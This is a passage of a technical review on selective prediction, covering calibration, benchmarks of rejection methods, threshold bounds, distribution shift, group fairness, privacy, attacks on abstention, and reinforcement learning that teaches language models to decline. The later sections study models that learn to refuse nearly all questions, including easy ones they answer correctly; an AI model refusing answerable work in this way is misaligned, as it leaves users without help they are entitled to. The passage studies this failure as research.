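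Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, measured the effect in ordinary classifiers. They minimized entropy to make separately trained networks agree more often on individual images. Expected calibration error rose from 3.71% to 6.17% on ImageNet and from 15.23% to 17.43% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it went from 4.04% to 4.19%, which is within the variation between runs. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point on all three. They chose the weight of the entropy term for its effect on agreement between networks, so the harm to calibration at Feng and colleagues' settings may be smaller or larger.

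The entropy term lowers the entropy of the network's predictions, whereas training methods for calibration usually fit the labels while raising it (*Selective Learning*, 2024). *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (2021) warns that such methods can damage the ranking of answers by reliability, as label smoothing did in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues. Anyone who trains with the entropy term and also needs calibrated probabilities should therefore recalibrate the network on held-out data.

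### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

The benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues is much broader, with 20 image datasets and 24 tabular ones. They compared the methods' error rates at seven target coverages and checked how closely each method met its target. They also examined which classes each method abstained on, how many inputs it could answer within an error limit, and whether it abstained on images of random noise.

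To combine results from datasets of different difficulty, they divided each method's error rate by that of always guessing the most common class. The table shows the two best and two worst methods on two-class datasets and on datasets with more classes. A dash means the method was not among the two best or two worst.

| Method | Two classes, 99% coverage | Two classes, 70% coverage | More classes, 99% coverage | More classes, 70% coverage |
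|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten networks, average softmax response | .485 | .365 | .182 | .117 |
| Softmax response | .488 | .363 | .197 | .127 |
| Gambler's loss, reserve | .615 | .564 | – | – |
| Second network that predicts the loss | .544 | .529 | .256 | .256 |
| Second network trained on a smooth risk-coverage loss | – | – | .252 | .217 |

At 99% coverage, a method answers almost everything, so differences in that column mostly reflect the quality of the classifier. On two-class data, the gambler's loss made about a quarter more errors than ordinary training, the reverse of the ImageNet-100 result. Training with an abstain output therefore does not reliably produce a better classifier.

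The two methods with a second network are also at a disadvantage because they train the classifier on only half of the data and use the other half for the second network. This may explain their high error at 99% coverage. It doesn't explain why, with more than two classes, predicting the loss gave the same relative error at 70% coverage, as if the model had declined inputs almost at random.

Pugnana and colleagues ranked the methods by relative error at each coverage. They used the Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance, and the Nemenyi test to compare every pair of methods. The ensemble ranked first at every coverage, but the group of methods not significantly different from the best contained between 8 and 14 methods. The gambler's reserve, SelectiveNet's selection head and ConfidNet were all significantly worse than the top-ranked methods at least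 once. Plain softmax response and self-adaptive training, with either score, were never significantly worse.

These tests do not prove that the leading methods are equally good, because a test that compares so many pairs can miss small differences. Pugnana and colleagues also used one split of each dataset and resampled only the test data, so the results do not reflect variation between training runs.

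Learned rejection did well on some of the other criteria. When Pugnana and colleagues allowed coverage to fall up to two percentage points short of the target, self-adaptive training with its abstain output met the target in 97.6% of tests on two-class data, more often than any other method. Under a strict error limit, SelectiveNet's error rate averaged 1.84 times the limit even with the entropy term and softmax response, while self-adaptive training with the same two additions averaged 0.32 times the limit.

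Like SelectiveNet, the gambler's loss tended to decline cases from the rarer class. At 70% coverage, that class's share of the answered cases was .41 times its share of all cases. The two methods that kept this ratio close to 1 both train with ordinary cross-entropy and change only the rejection rule. They decline inputs whose score for the rarer class falls between two limits.

### When joint training makes sense

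The theoretical case for joint training is clearest for small models, as the example of Cortes and colleagues showed. The story of Alice and Bob suggests that specialised training should help most when the model needs to answer only a few of its inputs.

The ImageNet-100 results don't show this advantage. With softmax response, the SelectiveNet trained for 50% coverage had an error rate of 0.85%, compared with 1.08% for the ordinary network. But the ordinary network's result varied by 0.28 points between runs. At the lowest coverage targets, where the advantage should be greatest, SelectiveNet's training failed. The networks had 34 layers and may have had enough capacity for all 100 classes, so small networks would be a better test.

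The evidence is better in regression, where there is no softmax response. Rubi and Katz's selection head ranked predictions better than interval width did, and training it together with the predictor usually helped a little.

Other tasks have class probabilities but need a different score. In medical image segmentation, a model marks the pixels that belong to a structure such as a tumour. The result is usually measured by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of correctly marked pixels divided by the sum of the marked pixels and the true tumour pixels. Suppose 100 of an image's 10,000 pixels show a tumour and the model marks 100 others. It labels 98% of the pixels correctly, but its Dice coefficient is 0. Averaging the confidence of all pixels could therefore make a useless result look reliable.

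In *Soft Dice Confidence*, Borges, Pacheco and Silva (2024) derived the ideal score for this measure and a fast approximation that uses only the pixel probabilities of a finished model. On six medical tasks, the approximation outperformed earlier scores, including some that needed extra data for tuning. The lack of a suitable softmax score is therefore not enough to justify joint training, because it may be possible to derive another score from the same outputs. Another option is to train a rejector afterwards, although Borges and colleagues note that it usually needs data the predictor has not seen.

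### Controls for a fair comparison

A fair comparison uses classifiers with the same full-coverage accuracy, or at least reports the accuracy of each. Jaeger and colleagues warn that AUROC alone can favor a worse classifier, because extra errors that are easy to detect raise it. Suppose the ninth of the ten example answers, with a confidence of .60, were wrong instead of correct. AUROC would rise from .81 to .92 even though the model made one more error. AURC would get worse, as it should, going from .128 to .149.

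The comparison should also include softmax response on the specially trained network, computed with enough numerical precision. Jaeger and colleagues found that the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounded many high confidences to exactly 1, which erased their order. For a large image network on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC of softmax response from .859 to .949. A reject output could easily have seemed better than softmax response because of this rounding alone.

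Methods must be compared at the same coverage on the test data, and setting the same target coverage is not enough. With self-adaptive training and softmax response on ImageNet-100, the error rate rises from 4.46% at 80% coverage to 8.04% at 90%, or about 0.36 points for each point of coverage. A method with coverage two points lower than another's would therefore have an error rate about 0.7 points lower from that alone, which is as much as the difference between softmax response and the abstain output at 80% coverage.

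Several training runs are necessary because the differences are often no larger than the variation between runs. The models must also make enough errors on the dataset for a reliable comparison. On CIFAR-10 at 70% coverage, an error rate of 0.3% means 21 errors in 7,000 answers, and chance would typically change that number by about five. Feng and colleagues recommend harder datasets such as Food101, but even these can be too easy at low coverage. At 10% coverage on Food101, self-adaptive training with softmax response made only about two errors in 2,525 answers.

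## Setting the threshold, and what fails when the data change

Coverage on new cases can differ from the target, so the user has to set the threshold after training, on data the network has not seen.

### Fixing the coverage

To answer 70% of cases, the user runs the trained model on held-out inputs, sorts the confidence scores and sets the threshold so that 70% of them are at or above it. For the ten example answers, that threshold is .80. Coverage depends only on the scores, so this step needs no labels.

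Geifman and El-Yaniv measured how far coverage drifts without this step. On CIFAR-10, they used the training images to set the threshold for softmax response, and for SelectiveNet they relied on the coverage penalty in its loss.

| Target coverage | Softmax response, test coverage | SelectiveNet, test coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 82.30% | 90.99% |
| 85% | 72.05% | 85.34% |
| 75% | 64.16% | 80.17% |
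| 70% | 60.19% | 77.34% |

A network is more confident on images it was trained on, so a threshold that accepts 75% of the training images accepts only 64% of new ones. SelectiveNet came closer to the target coverage, but it answered too many cases when the target was low and too few when it was high.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of held-out cases needed. If the model answers a share φ of all inputs, the share it answers in a random sample of n cases satisfies

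Pr(|observed share − φ| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For coverage within 2 points at 95% confidence, ε = .02 and δ = .05, so n = 3.69/.0008, or about 4,600 cases. Coverage within 1 point requires four times as many. The bound holds even though the sample determines the threshold, because the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality extends it to all thresholds at once, whereas Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a threshold fixed in advance. The figure of 4,600 is cautious; at 80% coverage, the usual normal approximation gives only about 1,500.

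### Capping the error rate

A limit on the error rate requires labels. Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed a procedure that works with any trained classifier and any confidence score. It sorts the labelled held-out cases by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. If the model answers n of these cases and makes k errors, the procedure finds the error rate b that solves

Σ C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ, summed over j = 0, …, k

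where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. If the true error rate were b, the model would make k or fewer errors with a probability of only δ, so b is an upper bound at confidence 1 − δ. If b is below the limit, the procedure lowers the threshold to answer more cases, and otherwise it raises it. Each step halves the remaining range. With 25,000 labelled cases it tries 15 thresholds, and it divides δ by 15 because each test could mislead by chance.

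Strict limits need many labels. With no errors, the equation becomes (1 − b)^n = δ, so certifying a 1% limit at 95% confidence at a single threshold takes 299 labeled answers, all correct. If one answer is wrong, it takes 473 in total.

Their best-known example uses ImageNet and counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five most probable. With an error limit of 2% and a stated confidence of 99.9%, a ResNet-50 answered 59.35% of the test images and got 1.89% of those wrong.

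However, the published bound appears too low for that confidence. The network answered 14,845 of the roughly 25,000 images used to set the threshold and got about 269 wrong. For these numbers, the equation gives a bound of about 2.3%, not 2.00%. A bound of 2.00% would hold with only about 95% confidence, even without the correction for trying several thresholds. The procedure is sound, but anyone who uses it should recompute the bound.

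The bound counts only answered cases. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) points out that choosing which cases to answer makes the answered cases differ statistically from the full held-out set, so a guarantee computed on the full set does not carry over to them.

### Separate limits for each class

A model can meet a limit on its overall error rate and still make many errors in a rare class. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) sets a limit on the error rate for each of two classes and minimizes abstention. The method trains one score per class, f₀ and f₁. A score of zero or more means the input could belong to that class, and the model abstains when both scores are zero or more. With a limit of 5%, each score must be zero or more for at least 95% of the cases in its own class.

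The loss needs a smooth penalty for inputs that both scores accept. Kalan and colleagues tried two, here with the hinge function φ(u) = max(0, 1 + u):

sum: max(0, φ(f₀) + φ(f₁) − 1)

product: φ(f₀) · φ(f₁)

When the scores are 3 and −1, the model gives a clear answer, but the sum penalty is 4 + 0 − 1 = 3, the same as for scores of 1 and 1, where the model abstains. The product is 0 in the first case and 4 in the second, so it penalizes the abstention and not the clear answer, but it is harder to optimize. The table gives abstention rates with both limits set at 5%. The earlier method applies thresholds to estimated class probabilities.

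| Dataset | Earlier method | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope signals | 59.7% | 51.1% | 43.3% |
| Vowel sounds | 56.1% | 52.9% | 44.8% |
| Motor faults | 28.3% | 6.4% | 1.7% |

The error rates averaged between 3.2% and 5.5%, so some were slightly over the limit. Each rate is a share of all cases in a class, including those the model declined. On the telescope data, the product version answered only 57% of cases, so errors of 4% to 5% of each class amount to about 8% of its answers. A user who wants a 5% error rate among answers needs a stricter limit.

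Kalan and colleagues also proved that the extra abstention caused by learning from n examples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no method can do better in the worst case. Halving the extra abstention therefore takes about four times as many examples.

### The sample cost of a strict threshold

A low abstention cost c, which means a high threshold 1 − c, can also require more training data. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, worked out how much more for two-class problems in which some rule from a known family labels every input correctly. At thresholds up to one half, abstaining does not reduce the worst-case expected loss. Above one half, it can reduce that loss by a factor of at most 1/(2c), which is 5 when c = .1.

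The family of rules determines how much of this gain is available. Suppose inputs lie evenly along a line and the label changes at one unknown point. After 100 examples, that point must lie between the last example with one label and the first with the other, a gap that holds about 2% of inputs on average. Suppose also that the loss is 1 for abstaining and 1/c for an error. Abstaining on every input in the gap gives an average loss of about .02, whatever c is. Guessing that the label changes at the middle of the gap mislabels about .5% of inputs, for an average loss of about .05 at c = .1 and .50 at c = .01.

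Abstention helps much less if the positive inputs form a box of unknown position and size. A small box could lie almost anywhere between the examples, so a cautious learner would have to abstain on too many inputs. With large samples, abstaining in this setting lowers the loss by at most a constant factor, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/c. Jiang's results assume labels without noise, so they describe how the number of examples needed grows rather than how many a real network needs.

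### When new cases come from a different distribution

All these procedures assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the data used to set the threshold. Suppose half of the held-out cases are easy and half are hard. The model answers 95% of the easy ones with a 1% error rate and 65% of the hard ones with a 10% error rate, for a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 4.7%. If the share of hard cases later rises to 80%, the same threshold gives a coverage of 71% and a selective risk of 7.6%. Without labels, the user can see the drop in coverage but not the rise in errors. Lowering the threshold to restore 80% coverage would probably add still more errors.

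This is a covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for a given input does not. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) extends error guarantees to such shifts by weighting the held-out cases to match the new mix. In the example, easy cases get a weight of .4 and hard ones 1.6, and the held-out data then give the correct 7.6%. In practice someone has to estimate the weights, and *Certify or Refuse* (2026) notes that one earlier guarantee simply assumes the estimates are accurate to a certain degree.

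Weighting fails when the new inputs have no counterpart in the held-out data. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) gives the example of a model that is trained on photographs of cats and must then classify paintings of cats. If the held-out images include no paintings, no choice of weights can estimate the error rate on paintings. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) claims no guarantee under shift, and uses a newer set of ImageNet test photographs only as a stress test.

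The ranking can get worse too. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* tested networks on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, at five levels of severity, and found that the networks' predictions became less trustworthy. Training for flat minima helped, raising AUROC by 13% on defocused CIFAR-10 images.

Unfamiliar classes cause a different problem. A classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" is wrong whenever it answers about a fox, however confident it is. Some systems add a detector for unfamiliar inputs. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, argue that this is not enough, because even a perfect detector would let through the model's errors on familiar inputs. They propose judging a confidence score by the errors that remain among all answered cases, whether familiar, shifted or from new classes. Jaeger and colleagues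 found that the usual detectors were best only when the new images looked very different from the training data, and lost their advantage when the new classes resembled the known ones.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested networks trained with the gambler's loss, with ConfidNet and with a third method that learns a confidence output. Simple scores based on the class probabilities were best at detecting ordinary errors. In convolutional networks, scores based on margins between classes were best at detecting unfamiliar images close to the training data. Scores based on the geometry of the network's internal features became more competitive for more distant images. A score chosen on familiar test data may therefore be a poor choice when the data change.

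They also predicted a shortlist of good scores from the geometry of a network's features, without using any unfamiliar data. The shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible score than the strongest single score did. This comparison favours the shortlist because it uses only the shortlist's best score, which a user would still have to find.

### Unequal errors across groups

Even when the data don't change, a threshold can lower the average error rate while raising it for some people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied five datasets in which a misleading feature usually accompanies the label. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lung often already have a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube. It then does badly on patients with fluid and no tube, who are the most likely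 to need a diagnosis.

Jones and colleagues used ordinary networks with softmax response. On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the networks answered fewer cases. But on CelebA, where the task is to recognize hair colour in photographs of celebrities, it fell for the group with the lowest accuracy. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage from full to half raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results.

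Their explanation uses the margin, which equals the confidence for a correct answer and minus the confidence for a wrong one. For two classes, they measure confidence as half the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the softmax response, so p = .50 gives 0 and p = .88 gives 1. With a threshold τ, the accuracy among answered cases is

share with margin ≥ τ / (share with margin ≥ τ + share with margin ≤ −τ)

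Suppose the margins in three groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and different means. A threshold of 1 has these effects:

| Mean margin | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy with the threshold | Coverage with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| .25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

In the last group, the most confident answers are the most likely to be wrong, so a stricter threshold raises the error rate. Jones and colleagues proved that for a broad family of symmetric curves, raising the threshold increases accuracy if accuracy starts at 50% or more, and decreases it otherwise. A separate threshold for the last group would not help, because its answers are ranked in the wrong order.

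They reduced the disparities by training the networks to minimize the loss of the group whose average loss was currently highest, instead of the average loss over all examples. The networks then had similar accuracies across groups at full coverage, and abstaining improved accuracy in the worst group on every dataset. This loss requires a group label for each training example, but not when the model is in use.

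### Privacy-preserving training

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can influence a trained model. Training caps each example's effect on every update and adds random noise. The number ε measures the protection, and a smaller ε means more privacy. In *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2023) measured how private training affects abstention. The table gives the average gap between each model's accuracy and that of a perfect ranking. They added the entropy term to every method and ranked the answers of SelectiveNet and self-adaptive training by softmax response.

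| Method | CIFAR-10, no privacy | CIFAR-10, ε = 7 | CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | SVHN, no privacy | SVHN, ε = 7 | SVHN, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | .019 | .105 | .205 | .008 | .020 | .040 |
| Self-adaptive training | .010 | .107 | .214 | .004 | .019 | .044 |
| SelectiveNet | .015 | .155 | .173 | .004 | .055 | .096 |
| Disagreement between checkpoints | .009 | .098 | .152 | .003 | .016 | .027 |

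Self-adaptive training lost its advantage over an ordinary network when training was private. SelectiveNet's performance usually fell more, because it trains a separate network for each target coverage and every run on the same data uses up some of the privacy allowance. The last method did best at both privacy levels shown. It compares the final answer with those of copies saved during a single run, which uses no extra privacy allowance.

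Part of the increase in the gap comes from lower accuracy. A random ranking has an average gap of .05 at 95% accuracy and .31 at 60%. Rabanser and colleagues give a small artificial example in which stronger privacy makes a model more confident in the same wrong answer, so privacy could plausibly damage the ranking too.

Abstaining can recover the accuracy lost to private training, but only if the model declines a large share of the images. On SVHN at ε = 1, softmax response had to decline 51% of the images to match the non-private network's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it had to decline 71% at ε = 7, and at ε = 1 it could not match the non-private network at any coverage.

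### Deliberate interference

People can also cause these failures deliberately. An attacker can alter an image in ways a person would not notice, so that the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence. A threshold does not stop such an input, because the alteration raises the score that is compared with the threshold.

One defence is to train a model that has a reject option on both normal and altered inputs. The loss rewards only the correct label on a normal input but also accepts abstaining on an altered one, which is easier than always finding the right label. However, the model may decline unusual but genuine inputs, and an attacker who knows the rejection rule can design inputs to pass it. Tests should therefore use attacks aimed at the whole system, including the rule, and report coverage on normal inputs. Theoretical work on abstaining under such attacks continued in 2026,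 but the losses in the earlier sections come without such measurements.

Attackers can also try to make a model abstain very often, which overloads the people who review declined cases. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which outsiders do this by tampering with training data or inputs.

Their own concern is that the model's operator could misuse abstention. A lender that wants to avoid certain applicants could train its model to be unsure about them, then send them through a long manual review without refusing a loan. They showed that this is possible by lowering a credit model's confidence for applicants under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home-improvement loan. Accuracy for this group stayed at about 94%, so an audit of accuracy would not have detected the change.

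Checking calibration can reveal the manipulation, because the model is right far more often than its stated confidence implies. In the credit model, the expected calibration error rose from 0.9% to 2.9%, and the error was 11% in the confidence band where the targeted applicants ended up. The proposed audit runs the model on reference cases chosen by the auditor and checks whether the calibration error in every band is within a public limit. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, shows that the results come from the operator's actual model without revealing the model.

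The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the credit model, but 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per photograph for a large image network. At that rate, auditing 1,000 photographs would take almost four days. The audit works only if the reference cases include enough people from the targeted group. Ordinary miscalibration can also cause a model to fail, so failure does not prove intent. A model can pass and still be unfair. If an operator collects too little data about a group, the model may be truly inaccurate for its members, have correctly low confidence and decline most of them.

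One of the experiments is a weaker test than it seems. The researchers aimed to lower confidence only for photographs of willows, 1% of the CIFAR-100 images, but the expected calibration error rose from 6.6% to 18.2%. Changing the confidence of 1% of cases can move this measure by at most two points, so the training seems to have changed the model's confidence on other images too. A manipulation limited to the willows would be harder to detect.

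### What to monitor in use

Coverage is the easiest metric to monitor because it needs no labels. For a model that answers 80% of 1,000 cases a day, chance alone typically moves daily coverage by about 1.3 points, so a fall of 5 points calls for an investigation. Coverage can also stay steady or even rise while errors increase, because the model may answer unfamiliar inputs confidently but wrongly.

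Estimating the error rate requires a random sample of answered cases, labelled by people who have not seen the model's answers. In 400 answers, an error rate of 2% produces about 8 errors and a rate of 4% about 16, so a sample of this size can reveal a doubling but not a small increase. If the error rate has risen, new unlabelled data can restore the coverage, but restoring the error limit requires repeating the procedure for capping errors on newly labelled cases.

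Both figures should also be broken down by group and by true class. A random sample of 400 answers contains only about 8 from a group that makes up 2% of them, so small groups need separate samples. It is also worth labelling some declined cases to check the answers the model would have given. If those answers are nearly always right for one group, as they were for the targeted loan applicants, the model is declining that group's cases without good reason.

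## Rewards that teach a language model to decline

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but only the whole answer can be judged correct, wrong or a refusal. Ordinary training compares each token with a reference text, so it has no natural place for a penalty on wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can include one because it scores whole answers. The model writes several answers to the same question, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. The negative of the average reward serves as the loss.

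Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns a, and a wrong answer earns −w. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, answering earns p − w(1 − p) on average. That is more than a when

p > (a + w)/(1 + w)

This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of (1 − a)/(1 + w). With no reward for abstaining (a = 0) and a penalty of 4.5 for errors (w = 4.5), the model should answer only when it is more than 82% sure. If abstaining earns the same as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess.

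### TruthRL and "I don't know" labels

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so the threshold is one half. They trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method that scores each answer against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

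Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. Suppose a group has one correct answer, two wrong ones and two refusals. The mean reward is −.2, and the advantages are 1.60 for the correct answer, −1.07 for each wrong one and .27 for each refusal. With these rewards, refusals gain probability exactly when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. Wei and colleagues describe refusals as penalized whenever the group contains a correct answer, but the refusals in this group have a positive advantage even though one answer is correct.

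The older approach is to fine-tune the model on examples of declining. R-Tuning, a method from 2024, builds these examples from the model's own failures. In Wei and colleagues' version, the model answers each training question 256 times. If every answer is wrong, "I don't know" becomes the reference answer, and otherwise the true answer stays. A question that the model gets right 5% of the time will almost certainly keep its true answer, which teaches the model to guess. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that the labels also describe only the version of the model that produced them. If later training teaches the model an answer, its "I don't know" label becomes wrong. TruthRL avoids this because it always grades the current model's answers.

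The table gives Wei and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions that the model answered from memory.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Reference answers only | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 75% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| Reward of +1 or −1, refusals count as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
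| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

R-Tuning and TruthRL declined about the same share of questions, but TruthRL had a much lower selective risk. Fine-tuning on reference answers alone made the model's answers worse. R-Tuning's refusals only made up for that harm, so its selective risk was the same as before training.

### Why the answer rate barely moves

Zhang and colleagues trained separate TruthRL models with three different abstention rewards and found that the choice of reward hardly changed how often the models answered, although it should affect this. The table shows the coverage for four of their nine combinations of model and dataset. Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA are sets of factual questions.

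| Abstention reward | Implied threshold | Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −.5 | .25 | 51.7% | 73.9% | 91.7% | 38.2% |
| 0 | .50 | 50.6% | 72.7% | 90.1% | 43.4% |
| .5 | .75 | 47.0% | 72.7% | 92.4% | 45.5% |

Coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was Llama on PopQA, where a higher reward for abstaining made the model answer more.

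The resulting behaviour can be far from optimal for the reward. With a reward of .5 for abstaining, Qwen2.5 got 37.7% of its answers on Natural Questions wrong. Each answer therefore earned .25 on average, half the reward for abstaining. Overfitting may contribute, since the model trained on the same 10,000 questions eight times and could have become more reliable on those than on new ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tried abstention rewards between −1 and 0 on Qwen2.5. At −1, where a refusal gets the same reward as an error, the model answered almost everything. At −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly, and higher rewards changed it little or in no consistent direction.

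GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably explains much of this jump. In a group of four wrong answers and one refusal, a refusal that earns 0 has an advantage of .8/.4 = 2. If it earns −.9, its advantage is .08/.04, which is also 2. When a group has only two kinds of outcome, the division removes the size of the gap between their rewards and keeps only the order. The size of the abstention reward then matters only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. With five answers per question, many groups lack at least one of the three.

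Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse a model that rarely answers. If only one response in a group of G is an answer, its advantage is +√(G − 1) if it is correct and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the penalty for wrong answers. Training therefore favours answering whenever the chance of success exceeds one half, even if a penalty of 4.5 was meant to set that threshold at .82. When answers are common, the full penalty still applies. On questions with a chance of success between .50 and .82, training raises the answer rate when answers are rare and lowers it when they are common, so the rate settles near 1/G.

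### Vanishing gradients

The main result of Che and colleagues concerns a more drastic failure, in which the model stops answering altogether. Let g be the probability that the model answers a question, and let v be the raw output that controls it, so that g = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Answering earns m = p − w(1 − p) on average and abstaining earns 0. Training usually also includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model, whose raw output was v₀. The slope of the whole objective with respect to v is

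g(1 − g) · [m − β(v − v₀)]

The first term in the brackets comes from the reward and the second from the penalty, which should keep the model from drifting too far from the original. Both are multiplied by g(1 − g), which is .25 when the model answers half the time and about .001 when it answers one time in a thousand, so the penalty's pull toward the original model weakens along with the reward signal.

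This would do no harm if each question had its own v, because the model would stop answering only the questions with a negative m. In a real network, questions share parameters. If answering every question gives a negative average reward, training on the many hard questions can lower the answer rate on the easy ones too. The average reward still rises towards zero as this happens, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

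Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions on which answering everything lost reward. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering 500 held-out easy questions fell from 1.000 to .008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering fell just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

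The loss of reward size within groups fits TruthRL's narrow range of answer rates better than the theory of Che and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues cite to explain it. The theory predicts a drift towards refusing nearly everything, but Zhang and colleagues' TruthRL models answered 19% to 92% of questions. Che and colleagues also give two reasons why TruthRL need not collapse. Its training questions may not meet the condition that answering everything loses reward, and its penalty of 1 already corresponds to a threshold of one half.

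### Two attempted remedies

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, blame the fixed abstention reward. They gave wrong answers 0 and correct answers 1, so the abstention reward was also the probability of being correct above which answering had a higher expected reward than declining. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B learned to decline everything when this reward was 0.5 or more, while Qwen3-8B almost never declined. This reward would produce some of this difference even if both models learned it perfectly, because before training Llama solved only 19% of the test problems on average and Qwen solved 75%.

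UCPO (uncertainty-aware policy optimization) computes the advantages of correct and wrong answers without the refusals. A refusal's advantage is then γ times that of a correct answer. If R, W and U are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals in the group,

γ = (1 − U) · W/(U + W) − U · R/(R + W)

With three right answers, three wrong ones and two refusals, γ is .33 and training encourages refusals. With one right answer, one wrong one and six refusals, γ is −.34 and training discourages them. If right and wrong answers are equally common, γ reaches zero when the model declines about 44% of the time. The formula has no penalty that a user could set, so it replaces one fixed balance with another. UCPO also discards any group without both a right and a wrong answer, so the model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong, which are the clearest case for declining.

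Zeng and colleagues report that 28.5% of Llama's answers to the mathematics problems were correct after UCPO, compared with 24.9% after training with a fixed reward of .5, but the comparison did not hold the share of problems answered constant. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on factual questions, Qwen2.5 trained with UCPO answered 37% of the PopQA questions and got 61% of those answers wrong.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, change the objective instead. For each question, with a as the value of declining, they maximize

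(1 − a) · log(probability of a correct answer) + a · log(1 − probability of a wrong answer)

As correct answers become rare, the slope of the first logarithm grows and offsets the vanishing factor, so a model that declines almost everything still gets a signal to answer. The tradeoff is a loss of consistency with Chow's rule. If an answer is correct with probability p, the ideal model always answers when p is above a, as Chow's rule requires. When p is lower, it still answers with probability (1 − a)/(1 − p). With a = .8 and p = .5, the model answers 40% of the time, while under Chow's rule it would always decline.

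They trained one model for five values of a, each with its own instruction in the prompt, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers fell from 79.1% of all problems at the least cautious setting to 8.9% at the most cautious, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Training can therefore produce a model with adjustable coverage. But the setting can't be read as a probability of being correct. If the model answered every problem at the least cautious setting, about a third of its answers at the most cautious setting were wrong, although a threshold of .8 should allow at most a fifth.

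### Better answers or better refusals?

Zhang and colleagues asked whether models trained to abstain are better at choosing what to decline or just give better answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, using R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO. They compared each trained model with the original model, withholding the original's least confident answers. An abstention-trained model has a single coverage, the share of questions it answers, so they set the confidence threshold to give the original model the same coverage.

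At matched coverage, a system can have fewer errors for two reasons: it turns wrong answers into right ones, or it withholds more of the answers that would have been wrong. Let r₀ be the starting model's error rate when it answers everything and φ the coverage. Let A be the number of answers corrected minus the number spoiled, divided by the number of questions answered. Let D be the share of declined questions that the starting model had answered wrongly. Then

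selective risk = r₀/φ − A − D · (1 − φ)/φ

Suppose the starting model makes 400 errors on 1,000 questions. Training corrects a net 50 answers, and the new model declines 300 questions, 250 of which the starting model got wrong. That leaves 400 − 50 − 250 = 100 errors in 700 answers, a risk of 14.3%. In the formula, r₀/φ is .571, A is 50/700 = .071, and D is 250/300 = .833, which lowers the risk by .357. Declining the same 300 questions without improving any answers would leave 150 errors, a risk of 21.4%.

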